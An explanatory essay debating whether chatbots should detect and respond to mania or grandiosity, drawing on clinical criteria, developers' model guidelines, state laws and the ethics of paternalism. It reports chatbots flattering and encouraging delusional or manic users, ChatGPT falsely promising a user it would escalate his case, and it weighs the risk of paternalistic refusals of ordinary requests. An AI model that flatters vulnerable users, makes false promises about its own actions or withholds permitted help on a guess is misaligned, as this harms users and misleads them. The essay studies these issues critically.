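# Should chatbots detect and respond to signs of mania or grandiosity?

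## What mania and grandiosity are, and how they appear in a chat

Mania is a distinct period of elevated or irritable mood and increased energy, severe enough to impair a person's life, require hospital care or include psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). Someone in a manic state may sleep three hours and feel rested, talk almost without pause, start several ventures at once and spend money they do not have. Many people with mania also show grandiosity, an inflated sense of their own importance, powers or mission. People in these states talk to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some chatbots have encouraged them. Whether chatbots should look for these states, and how they should respond, depends partly on how clinicians define them and how much they show in typed text.

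### Mania, hypomania and bipolar disorder

Clinicians mostly work from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Under the DSM-5-TR criteria, as Muhammad (2026), in *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, sets them out, a manic episode lasts at least a week, or any length of time if the person needs hospital care. Mood is abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable, and activity or energy is abnormally high. The person also has at least three of seven symptoms:

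- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- a decreased need for sleep
- more talk than usual, or pressure to keep talking
- flight of ideas or racing thoughts
- distractibility
- more goal-directed activity, or physical agitation
- heavy involvement in activities that are likely to end painfully

In a manic episode, the symptoms must be a noticeable change from the person's usual behaviour, and the raised mood and energy must be present most of the day, nearly every day, according to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The episode must also cause marked impairment, require hospital care or include psychosis, and it must not be the result of a drug or another illness.

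Hypomania has the same symptoms in a milder form. It needs to last only four days, and it doesn't involve marked impairment or psychosis. One manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic episode and one episode of major depression, with no manic episodes. According to Muhammad, roughly 1 to 2.4% of adults worldwide have bipolar disorder. The disorder usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood.

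There is no sharp line between mild manic symptoms and a hypomanic episode. *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* (Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler, 2020) applied the ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria to 475 people from a Swiss cohort whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly up to about the age of 50. After weighting to represent the population, the two manuals gave similar rates of mania: 5.4% had had an episode under ICD-11 and 4.7% under DSM-5. The rates of hypomania were further apart, at 9.9% and 2.2%, because DSM-5 requires an unequivocal change in functioning that other people can observe. The current edition of the DSM keeps the DSM-5 thresholds. Under ICD-11, a further 28% of the population had had some manic symptoms without ever having an episode. The paper adds that hypomania can sometimes be welcome, because it can increase creativity and the capacity for work.

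### What a written conversation can show

Some of the criteria concern a person's thoughts and plans, which people readily type into a chat. Others concern physical signs, how long symptoms last, or what other people notice.

| Criterion | What a chat may contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated or irritable mood | Exuberant or hostile wording | Whether the mood lasts through the day and the week |
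| Grandiosity | Claims of special powers, a mission or a great discovery | Whether the claim is true, a joke, fiction or a fixed belief |
| Decreased need for sleep | Remarks about sleep; messages at all hours | Whether the person feels rested, lies awake or works nights |
| Talkativeness, racing thoughts | Long, frequent messages and abrupt changes of subject | How fast the person talks, and how much they usually write |
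| Agitation, distractibility | Half-finished requests | Mostly a matter for someone in the room |
| Risky activity | Plans to spend, gamble or resign | Whether the person can afford it, and whether they do it |
| Change from usual, impairment | The person's own account | Needs history and someone who knows them |
| No drug or illness as the cause | Mention of drugs, if the person offers it | Needs history, an examination and often tests |

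A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has a little of the user's history, but only what the user chose to type. Clinicians also use other sources. In *Delusional Themes Across Affective and Non-Affective Psychoses* (Picardi, Fonzi and colleagues, 2018), which compared the delusions of 830 psychiatric patients in Italy, clinicians supplemented structured interviews with referral notes, medical records and reports from people close to the patient.

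*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case that shows the value of those other people. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights, grew euphoric and came to believe that his brain had been "rewired" and perfected. His partner and a friend saw the change and went with him to a British emergency department, though he was mainly concerned about the insomnia.

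### Grandiosity without mania, and mania without grandiosity

Grandiosity is only one of the seven symptoms the DSM lists for mania, so a person can be manic without it. If the mood is irritable and not elated, the DSM requires four symptoms instead of three, and *Irritable mood and the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* points out that talkativeness, distractibility, little need for sleep, racing thoughts and agitation can meet that requirement. A system that looked only for messianic claims would miss someone with those symptoms. Looking for irritability instead would not help much because, as *Irritability in the Mix* explains, it is common in mania but far from specific to it, and the DSM also lists it as a symptom of depression in children and adolescents.

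Grandiosity also occurs outside mania. Its extreme form is the grandiose delusion, which *Grandiose Ideas in Schizophrenia* (Bortolon, Capdevielle and colleagues, 2018) defines as a false belief in one's inflated worth, power or special identity that persists despite undeniable evidence against it. *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions* (Isham, Griffith and colleagues, 2019) summarises research that found such delusions in about two thirds of people with bipolar disorder and about half of those with schizophrenia. Picardi and colleagues found much lower rates, 20% in bipolar mania and 7% in schizophrenia, probably because they counted only delusions that scored high on a severity scale at one assessment. Their sample had about twice as many patients with schizophrenia as with current bipolar mania, so roughly two patients with schizophrenia had a grandiose delusion for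 every three manic patients who did.

Grandiosity is distinctive of mania when it comes with other signs, above all less sleep, more energy and a recent change from the person's usual self. Without them, it may have another explanation. In narcissism it is a lasting trait. Cocaine and other stimulants can produce it for an evening. Plenty of healthy people also have ambitions far beyond their prospects. Most founders who expect to build a billion-dollar company won't, but that expectation is rarely a sign of illness.

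People with grandiose beliefs may not sound arrogant. Isham and colleagues interviewed 15 patients, six of them with bipolar disorder, and found that such beliefs were distinct from arrogance and gave people purpose, belonging or a way to make sense of odd events. One man, diagnosed with a psychotic disorder rather than bipolar disorder, believed he was Albert Einstein reborn, with advanced mathematical abilities. In a chat, a belief like that could first appear as a polite request to check a proof.

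### Insight, and why self-report fails

Insight is a person's awareness that they are ill, and it tends to fall as mania rises. *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* (Chang and Huang, 2025) assessed 52 inpatients in Taiwan and found a correlation of 0.81 between the severity of mania and lack of insight. Part of this correlation arises because the severity scale includes an item on insight, but single symptoms such as raised activity and rapid speech correlated with poor insight almost as strongly. The patients had been in hospital for at least two weeks when they were assessed, so people at the height of an episode probably have even less insight than the study found.

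Asking people how they feel therefore works better for detecting depression than mania. *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies in which people with bipolar disorder rated their own mood on a phone or computer. Their ratings matched clinicians' scores for depression in all six studies, but for mania in only two of seven. Lost insight may not be the only reason, because the closest match for mania came from a study that included inpatients, and outpatients may have had too little mania to measure. *Validity of the Aktibipo Self-rating Questionnaire for the Digital Self-assessment of Mood* found the same gap with a later questionnaire, reporting a correlation of 0.32 for mania and 0.53 for depression, but it also cites a review in which several other self-tests for mania did well.

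People can also have partial insight during mania, and a chatbot can mistake this for a sign that they aren't manic. The man in Shah and Morrin's case asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This reasoning was plausible but wrong, because a person can be curious about mania while manic. When doctors examined him, he had fixed grandiose delusions and little insight.

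Even people with good insight into their illness may not want to prevent mania. Pontin, Peters and colleagues (2009), in *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder*, interviewed people about a programme that teaches patients to spot early warning signs of an episode, and some were not motivated to prevent mania.

### What an episode can cost

Much of the harm from mania falls under the seventh symptom on the list. The Johns Hopkins Guides, a clinical reference, give spending, gambling and promiscuity as typical risks, along with rash, aggressive and at times violent behaviour. Over the years, repeated episodes disrupt relationships, jobs and finances. Grandiose delusions add other dangers, whatever the diagnosis. Patients studied by Isham and colleagues had tried to fly or walk on water, gone home with strangers they took for God, and been ridiculed and rejected.

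Bipolar disorder carries about nine times the usual risk of suicide, according to research cited in *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2025). That figure covers the whole disorder, including depression, and doesn't isolate the risk from mania. Treatment can also be long. The man in the British case spent about two weeks in hospital, initially under compulsory detention, and later another six weeks as a voluntary patient, for a single episode that drugs had probably triggered.

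### Why a chatbot is not like a friend

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists studies in which sycophancy varied with the model, language and topic.

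Flattery is easy to spot when the user has a fact wrong, but harder when there is no correct answer to compare the reply with, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) notes. Much of what a manic person brings to a chat has no correct answer, such as a plan, a feeling or a new sense of purpose. Accepting the user's framing is a form of sycophancy that matters especially here. If someone asks how to announce their discovery to the world by Friday, a chatbot that offers only a publicity schedule has accepted that the discovery is real.

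Chatbots' tendency to agree with users comes largely from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then have people score its answers, and use the scores to adjust the model. People like to hear that they are right. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters therefore reward agreement, and the model learns to agree whether or not it serves the user in the long run.

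A friend may also flatter, but a friend remembers what the person was like last month, needs to sleep at night, and can call the person's partner. A chatbot answers at any hour and usually has only the user's own account of their life. Dohnány and colleagues add that chatbots back down too readily when a user pushes back, and that a user who dislikes an answer can start a new conversation. The patient in the British case later described a conversation that never ended "because the computer can always reply".

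In the editorial *Chatbots and delusions*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard tested this by posing to ChatGPT as someone who was at least hypomanic. It kept up with his jumps from topic to topic and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He staged this single conversation to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often real users get such replies. Models also differ. When the British patient gave another chatbot the same prompt, it suggested that he speak to a doctor.

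### Measuring accuracy, and three separate decisions

Any method of spotting mania from text will miss some people and wrongly flag others. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone. The chance that a given flag is right is a separate measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group being tested. The same method can be right about most of the people it flags in a psychiatric clinic but wrong about most of those it flags among the general public. The base rate among chatbot users is low. Shah and Morrin quote an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

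All of these measures presuppose some agreement about who is a true case, but agreement on hypomania is limited. In the Swiss cohort, 48 people met the ICD-11 criteria, 15 met the DSM-5 criteria, and only 10 met both, so a detector's score would depend on which manual its makers had used.

Whether chatbots should "detect and respond" to mania involves three decisions that people often conflate. The first is whether software should examine conversations for signs of a manic state at all, which raises concerns about privacy and error even if nothing follows from it. The second is whether to tell users, who may have little insight into their state, that their messages look like mania. The third is whether to act, which could mean declining to polish a reckless business plan, suggesting sleep or a doctor, or alerting a contact whom the user named while well. A chatbot could detect mania and act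 on it without telling the user, by becoming less effusive. It could also act without detecting anything, by urging every user who wants to resign that night to wait until morning.

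## The view that a chatbot should notice and speak up

On this view, a chatbot should watch for signs of mania in ordinary conversations, tell the user when it finds cause for concern, and avoid helping with plans that seem to be part of an episode. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have written versions of this into their models' instructions. US state officials have also pressed companies to stop chatbots from encouraging delusions, although state laws on detection deal with suicide and self-harm.

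### The duty-of-care argument

The argument for speaking up is that a chatbot may have the only evidence that a person has slept three hours, that their messages are getting longer and wilder, and that an idea they had on Monday is now a company. At 3 a.m. their partner is asleep, and their doctor may not see them for weeks. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man who became severely manic over eight weeks of conversations with a chatbot. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whose delusions of saving the world ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month. Adler calls that episode psychosis, not mania, but few friends or doctors have such a detailed record of either.

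Other people sometimes notice first. In the British case described earlier, the man's partner and a friend saw the change and went with him to hospital. The argument for a chatbot speaking up is strongest for people who live alone or have stopped talking to those around them.

Low insight is another reason to speak up. With most illnesses, a chatbot could reasonably wait for the user to ask for help, but a person with mania may never ask, because they feel better than they have in years. A chatbot that discusses mania only on request will miss many of the people who most need to hear about it. It also makes sense to bring it up early, while the person can still take it in.

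Defenders of this view also doubt that a chatbot can stay neutral by saying nothing, because carrying out a grandiose request accepts its premise even without praise. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT went much further and told him the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that software can detect this kind of encouragement. But the tools were flagging the chatbot's replies, so the result doesn't show that they could detect whether Brooks was ill.

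There may also be no human to step in. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it assured him it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which Adler describes as a false promise.

Finally, a concerned remark seems to do little harm. Suppose a needless remark causes a healthy user one unit of annoyance, while a remark to someone who really is manic prevents 100 units of harm on average, allowing for those who ignore it. Speaking up is then worthwhile if the chance of mania is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If few people act on such remarks and the average benefit is only 10 units, the chance has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends on the remark doing some good and a false alarm being a minor nuisance.

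OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that unsafe conversations are so rare that the company has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of them.

OpenAI also says there that it chose to work on psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. Its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The clinicians it consulted agreed with these priorities, but when they judged whether particular replies were desirable, they reached the same conclusion only 71 to 77% of the time. Those figures cover mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI, not mania alone.

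### OpenAI's rule and the flight to Iceland

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to include delusions and mania. Under the new rule, a model should try to recognise potential signs of either and "respond safely and empathetically", affirming the user's feelings without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can switch it off, and asking the model to stop worrying shouldn't work.

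In one of the examples, headed "Prominent signs of mania", a user who has not slept for two nights feels incredible and closer to "universal truths". The user wants to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots", and asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland leaving the next day.

In the reply OpenAI approves, the model acknowledges how energised and inspired the user feels, then observes that they have slept very little and might be making a big decision impulsively. It suggests rest and encourages them to talk to a mental health professional or a trusted loved one. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the model marvels at the user's energy, proposes to "tap into this flow-state immediately" and offers cheap flights for the next day.

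The rejected reply both flatters the user and finds the flights. OpenAI doesn't grade a reply that does only one of these, such as one that expresses the same concern as the approved reply but still lists the flights and points out which tickets are refundable. The approved reply never mentions flights, so it neither carries out the request nor openly refuses it. Some of OpenAI's other examples include an intermediate reply labeled as having "minor issues". One would have been useful here, because the hard part is deciding whether to do what the user asked.

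In its examples, OpenAI treats mania more cautiously than a delusion that isn't upsetting the user. If a user calmly states that newscasters can read their thoughts, the approved reply only invites them to consider other explanations. If the user adds that the experience is stressful, the reply suggests seeing a clinician. The Iceland user feels wonderful, yet the approved reply recommends a professional straight away. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but there are good reasons for it. The Iceland user plans to fly the next day, and mania can feel wonderful, so distress is a poor warning sign of it.

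According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT has used software to route sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that handle them better. Such a system can act on what it detects without raising a concern with the user, though ChatGPT reveals which model is active if asked. A router that relied mainly on signs of distress could miss someone who was elated.

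The approved Iceland reply doesn't contain the word "mania". A separate section of the Model Spec says models should not give diagnoses in conversations about mental health or quit them. These passages describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. Its release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the mania rule, although the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Two of these values, "human agency" and "care", could easily conflict when a user may be manic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as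 strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says care includes attending to their circumstances.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. The new text covers requests a user may later regret, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish, then let them go ahead.

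That principle clearly supports warning the Iceland user, but it gives less support to leaving out the flights. It also assumes that the user can reflect, an ability that mania may impair. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 Iceland example has the same weakness, since few people would defend the reply that OpenAI rejects.

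### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic guides Claude partly through a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a version dated 1 September 2026 that mentions mania by name. If Claude notices signs that someone is "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, though it can validate the person's emotions. It should share its concerns openly, and it can suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. Claude should also watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops.

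Several other instructions limit how Claude can do this:

- It should avoid claims about anyone's mental state, because it relies on what the user writes and can't verify it.
- It shouldn't name a diagnosis that the user hasn't disclosed, unless the user raises the label first.
- It shouldn't go back over the conversation or its own earlier behaviour when it raises a concern.
- It shouldn't treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality.

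These instructions are compatible as long as Claude sticks to what the user has written. For example, it could reply, "You've slept three hours and you're planning to resign tomorrow. I'm worried about how fast this is moving. Could you talk to your sister or a doctor first?" Claude would then be expressing concern openly without naming an illness or claiming to know the user's state of mind.

The difficulty comes if the user asks, "Worried about what?" The honest answer is mania, but Claude shouldn't use that word because the user hasn't. Anthropic's instruction is about people who don't realise they have symptoms, and they are the least likely to mention the diagnosis. Someone who mentions having bipolar disorder can therefore receive a plainer warning than someone in a first episode, who may not know what to call it and so can't look it up.

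This restriction exists because Claude can't examine anyone, and a healthy user could be hurt or alarmed if software suggested that they had a serious mental illness. If the user asks "Do you think I'm manic?", they have raised the label themselves, so Claude can discuss it, though it still can't make a diagnosis.

The instruction not to go back over the conversation is also a problem because the best evidence that a user has changed may be in earlier messages. "On Monday you wanted to keep your job" is more persuasive than a general expression of worry. Anthropic probably wants to prevent Claude from reciting symptoms or apologising at length, and a short reference to an earlier message may be acceptable. But if Claude praised the plan an hour ago, the user can fairly ask what has changed, and a full answer would have to mention the praise.

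The instruction about disagreement guards against a different mistake, treating persistence alone as a symptom. A user who keeps defending a theory against Claude's objections may be right, or merely stubborn. Clinically, grandiosity alone isn't enough to indicate mania either. Claude still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and Anthropic gives it no test for that. Anthropic also asks for consistent care throughout the conversation but doesn't say whether Claude should repeat a concern the user has dismissed.

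Anthropic does not settle whether Claude should find the flights to Iceland, either. It tells Claude to avoid reinforcing false beliefs, but also to respect people's ability to make informed decisions. Claude could follow both instructions by voicing its concern and then listing the flights, or it could decide that a search would reinforce the belief behind the trip.

Other developers now face outside tests of how their models respond to mania. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 variants of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that newer models were much better at responding to users in obvious crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could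 study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that evaluators usually test.

### What officials and the law require

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The attorneys general demanded concrete steps to reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). The incidents that prompted the letter included suicides and hospital admissions for psychosis. Pennsylvania's Office of Attorney General led the group with its counterparts in New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts. It says the safeguards they wanted included safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. They asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

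A company could adopt all three of those safeguards without checking any user for mania. For example, it could test its model for flattery and withdraw the model if it failed. The letter therefore gives more direct support to the claim that chatbots shouldn't endorse delusions than to the claim that they should look for illness.

State laws do require detection, but of suicidal thoughts or self-harm rather than mania or grandiosity. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have protocols to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*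 explains that California requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. Connecticut began requiring reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm on 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* finds that all 12 laws it covers share a core duty for operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help. A manic user could trigger that duty by expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but not by showing signs of mania alone.

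MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* defines a crisis protocol more broadly, as one that covers suicide, self-harm "or other crisis situations", which might include a manic emergency. That definition comes from a glossary rather than a statute. A California bill that the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarised in April would require companion chatbots to detect "credible crisis expressions". After two such expressions within 72 hours, the operator would have to pause the conversation and direct the user to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Whether such a rule covered mania would depend on how lawmakers defined a crisis.

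It would also depend on which products the law covered. These laws regulate companion chatbots, and people disagree about how broad that category should be. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a trade association objected that California's definition is too broad and said it preferred New York's. A narrow definition could leave out some general-purpose chatbots, which people in manic states also use.

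Extending the detection duty to mania would be difficult. Several of the new laws require "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* points out that companies still have to work out when a user is expressing them. A manic user's messages may contain even fewer clear signs. For example, someone might write that they feel incredible and want to fly to Iceland tomorrow, without mentioning suicide or self-harm.

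## The view that a chatbot should not judge a user's mental state

Opponents hold that a chatbot should answer what people ask and leave their state of mind alone unless they bring it up. If someone asks for flights to Iceland, the chatbot should find flights. It doesn't have to flatter users, because it can point out that a proof fails or that a business will lose money without forming an opinion about why the user believes in it. Four largely independent arguments support this view. A perfect detector of mania, for example, would overcome the argument from competence but not the argument from autonomy.

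### Competence

A psychiatrist who suspects mania can watch the person speak, call a relative, order a drug test and schedule another visit. A chatbot sees only what the user writes. If a user mentions sleeping three hours and having a grand plan, that may mean mania, but it may also mean a newborn, a product launch or a novel with a manic narrator. Usually the chatbot can find out only by asking the user.

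In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated 9 November, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis. A question about sleep might not count, but Claude is still supposed to voice concern without much of the questioning a clinician would use to check whether the concern was justified.

Long conversations can also impair a chatbot's judgement. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said chatbots deep in a conversation can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory. A chatbot that has spent three weeks helping a user build a theory is therefore badly placed to judge whether the theory is a symptom.

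OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Mowshowitz puts the rate of these conditions in the population at least ten times higher. The comparison is rough, because people with bipolar disorder spend most weeks outside a manic episode. But the most likely explanations for the gap are that the software misses many cases or that most people in these states don't reveal them to ChatGPT, and either would be another reason not to rely on chats to judge a user's mental state.

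The best reply is that a chatbot can notice signs of trouble without diagnosing them. A hotel receptionist needs no medical training to tell a guest, "You've been up for two nights, are you all right?" A chatbot may also have evidence that a doctor lacks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), which is about psychosis rather than mania, points out that each reply in a conversation can look harmless while the whole conversation shows a person getting worse. This reply supports letting a chatbot comment on what the user has written, but not letting it conclude that the user is manic.

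The competence argument also implies that a chatbot can't judge a user to be well, which its supporters can overlook. In the British case, ChatGPT treated a manic man's curiosity about mania as a sign that he didn't have it. Anyone who accepts the competence argument should object to that judgement of his mental state as strongly as to a false alarm.

### Autonomy and paternalism

A travel agent sells tickets to adults without first asking whether they are elated, devout, reckless or wrong. If a chatbot finds flights for a calm customer but not for an exuberant one, it has withheld an ordinary service because of an illness it has guessed at, which critics would call paternalism.

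The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will be good for them. Expressing concern barely interferes, since a user who reads "you've hardly slept, and this is a big decision" still has every option they had before. Leaving out the flights interferes more, even though the user can find them elsewhere in a minute.

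How the chatbot withholds help also matters. The encyclopedia's clear cases of interference include lying and withholding information that a person has a right to. A user has no obvious right to have a chatbot look up fares, but a chatbot that quietly changes the subject gives them less chance to object or go elsewhere than one that openly declines.

Under the definition's third condition, a company that withholds help mainly to avoid lawsuits isn't acting paternalistically, though its users have even less reason to be grateful than if it were. Mowshowitz worries that this kind of self-protection shapes some of OpenAI's mental health rules.

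#### Hard and soft paternalism

Opponents of paternalism mostly object to the hard kind. According to *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that hard paternalism interferes with a person's voluntary choices about their own affairs, while soft paternalism interferes with choices about those affairs that are substantially nonvoluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism in much the same way.

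The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and in the encyclopedia's version nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist may sometimes stop him anyway.

Severe mania fits the soft category fairly well. Mill's man at the bridge lacks a fact, while a manic person may know exactly what the ticket costs and how little they have slept but be unable to give those facts their usual weight. Feinberg's view also covers this case. According to the encyclopedia, it allows others to provide information or point out defects in a person's reasoning when that person isn't acting fully voluntarily, but they must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes.

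Hypomania is a harder case because it doesn't markedly impair people, and they may never regret a bold decision they made during it.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. On one view, we may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Mania can affect both beliefs and values. A user who quits their job because they expect a Nobel Prize by spring is probably mistaken about a fact. A user who quits because life is short may have changed their priorities or may be manic, and could type the same message in either case.

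#### Whether suspicion is enough

In Mill's example, the bystander knows that the bridge is damaged and is unsure only whether the walker knows. A chatbot is often unsure whether there is any danger and whether the user is impaired. Suspicion can still justify a brief check, such as a question or a warning before the chatbot helps, because the bystander also stops the walker to find out what he knows.

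It gives much weaker support for continuing to refuse. The man at the bridge can end the pause by showing that he understands the danger, but a chatbot that suspects mania may not believe a user who insists they are fine, and then the pause has no clear end. If the user is in fact well, the chatbot has overridden a competent adult's voluntary choice, which is hard paternalism, even though its reason was a soft paternalist one.

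The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, is a useful comparison, although Parliament wrote it for people such as carers and doctors, not chatbots. Under the Act, others must assume that an adult can make a decision unless they establish otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show incapacity. They assess capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, based on whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. Someone in a manic state could be unable to weigh the information about a large investment and still be able to choose a restaurant. So even an accurate detector of mania wouldn't settle which requests a chatbot should refuse.

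Under Anthropic's November prompt for Claude Opus 5, Claude should similarly treat users as capable adults unless it suspects they are minors, and should decline a request only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Helping someone buy a plane ticket would rarely create such a risk. Helping them empty their pension that night might, but Claude would need evidence about the plan as well as the user's mood.

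The best reply to the autonomy argument is that a short restriction can protect a person's long-term freedom. An episode of mania can leave someone without the savings and job on which many later choices depend. The encyclopedia also describes a contractualist defence, which holds that interference is justified if people would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. Its example is that people who know they are prone to depression might accept short-term intervention to prevent suicide. Many people might accept a similar rule for mania, but only for times when they were ill, and they would probably want better evidence of illness than a chatbot's guess.

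### Stigma and discounted testimony

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined testimonial injustice as prejudice causing a listener to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. A psychiatric label can have this effect long after an episode has ended. Kay Redfield Jamison, a psychologist who studies bipolar disorder and has it herself, wondered in her memoir *An Unquiet Mind* (1995) whether colleagues who knew of her illness would see her questions at a scientific meeting as the product of years of research or only as a patient's personal grievance.

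The label can also change how people see themselves. Inder and colleagues (2008), in *"I Actually Don't Know Who I Am"*, interviewed people with bipolar disorder and found confusion, self-doubt, and a sense of self that others had defined by the illness. A chatbot that questions an excited message could give them another reason to doubt that the excitement is really theirs.

A chatbot that suspects mania can easily misread a denial. People with mania often don't recognize that they are ill, so "I'm not manic, I'm just happy" may look like further evidence of illness. But a denial is evidence of mania only if manic people deny it more often than well people do. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance of mania at 20%, and that 80% of manic users and 95% of well users would deny it. After a denial, the chance falls to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a denial deserves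 little weight and shouldn't count against the user.

Tests of chatbots could encourage them to mistake passion or ambition for mania. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a scenario in which friends or clinicians have raised concerns about possible mania, and the simulated user puts their behaviour down to "mere passion, ambition, or personality". The audit labels this "minimization". The label is fair when the simulated user is supposed to be manic, but some real users who give this explanation will be right. A developer who trained a model on many such scenarios, and few in which the concerns were mistaken, might teach it to treat the explanation as a symptom.

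A chatbot's suspicion about a user's mental state may also persist because its earlier replies affect its later ones. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that a model reads the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Anthropic was describing models that continue conversations other models had handled badly, but the same tendency could preserve a wrong suspicion, so that a user who later complained about a landlord might get a reply about their mood.

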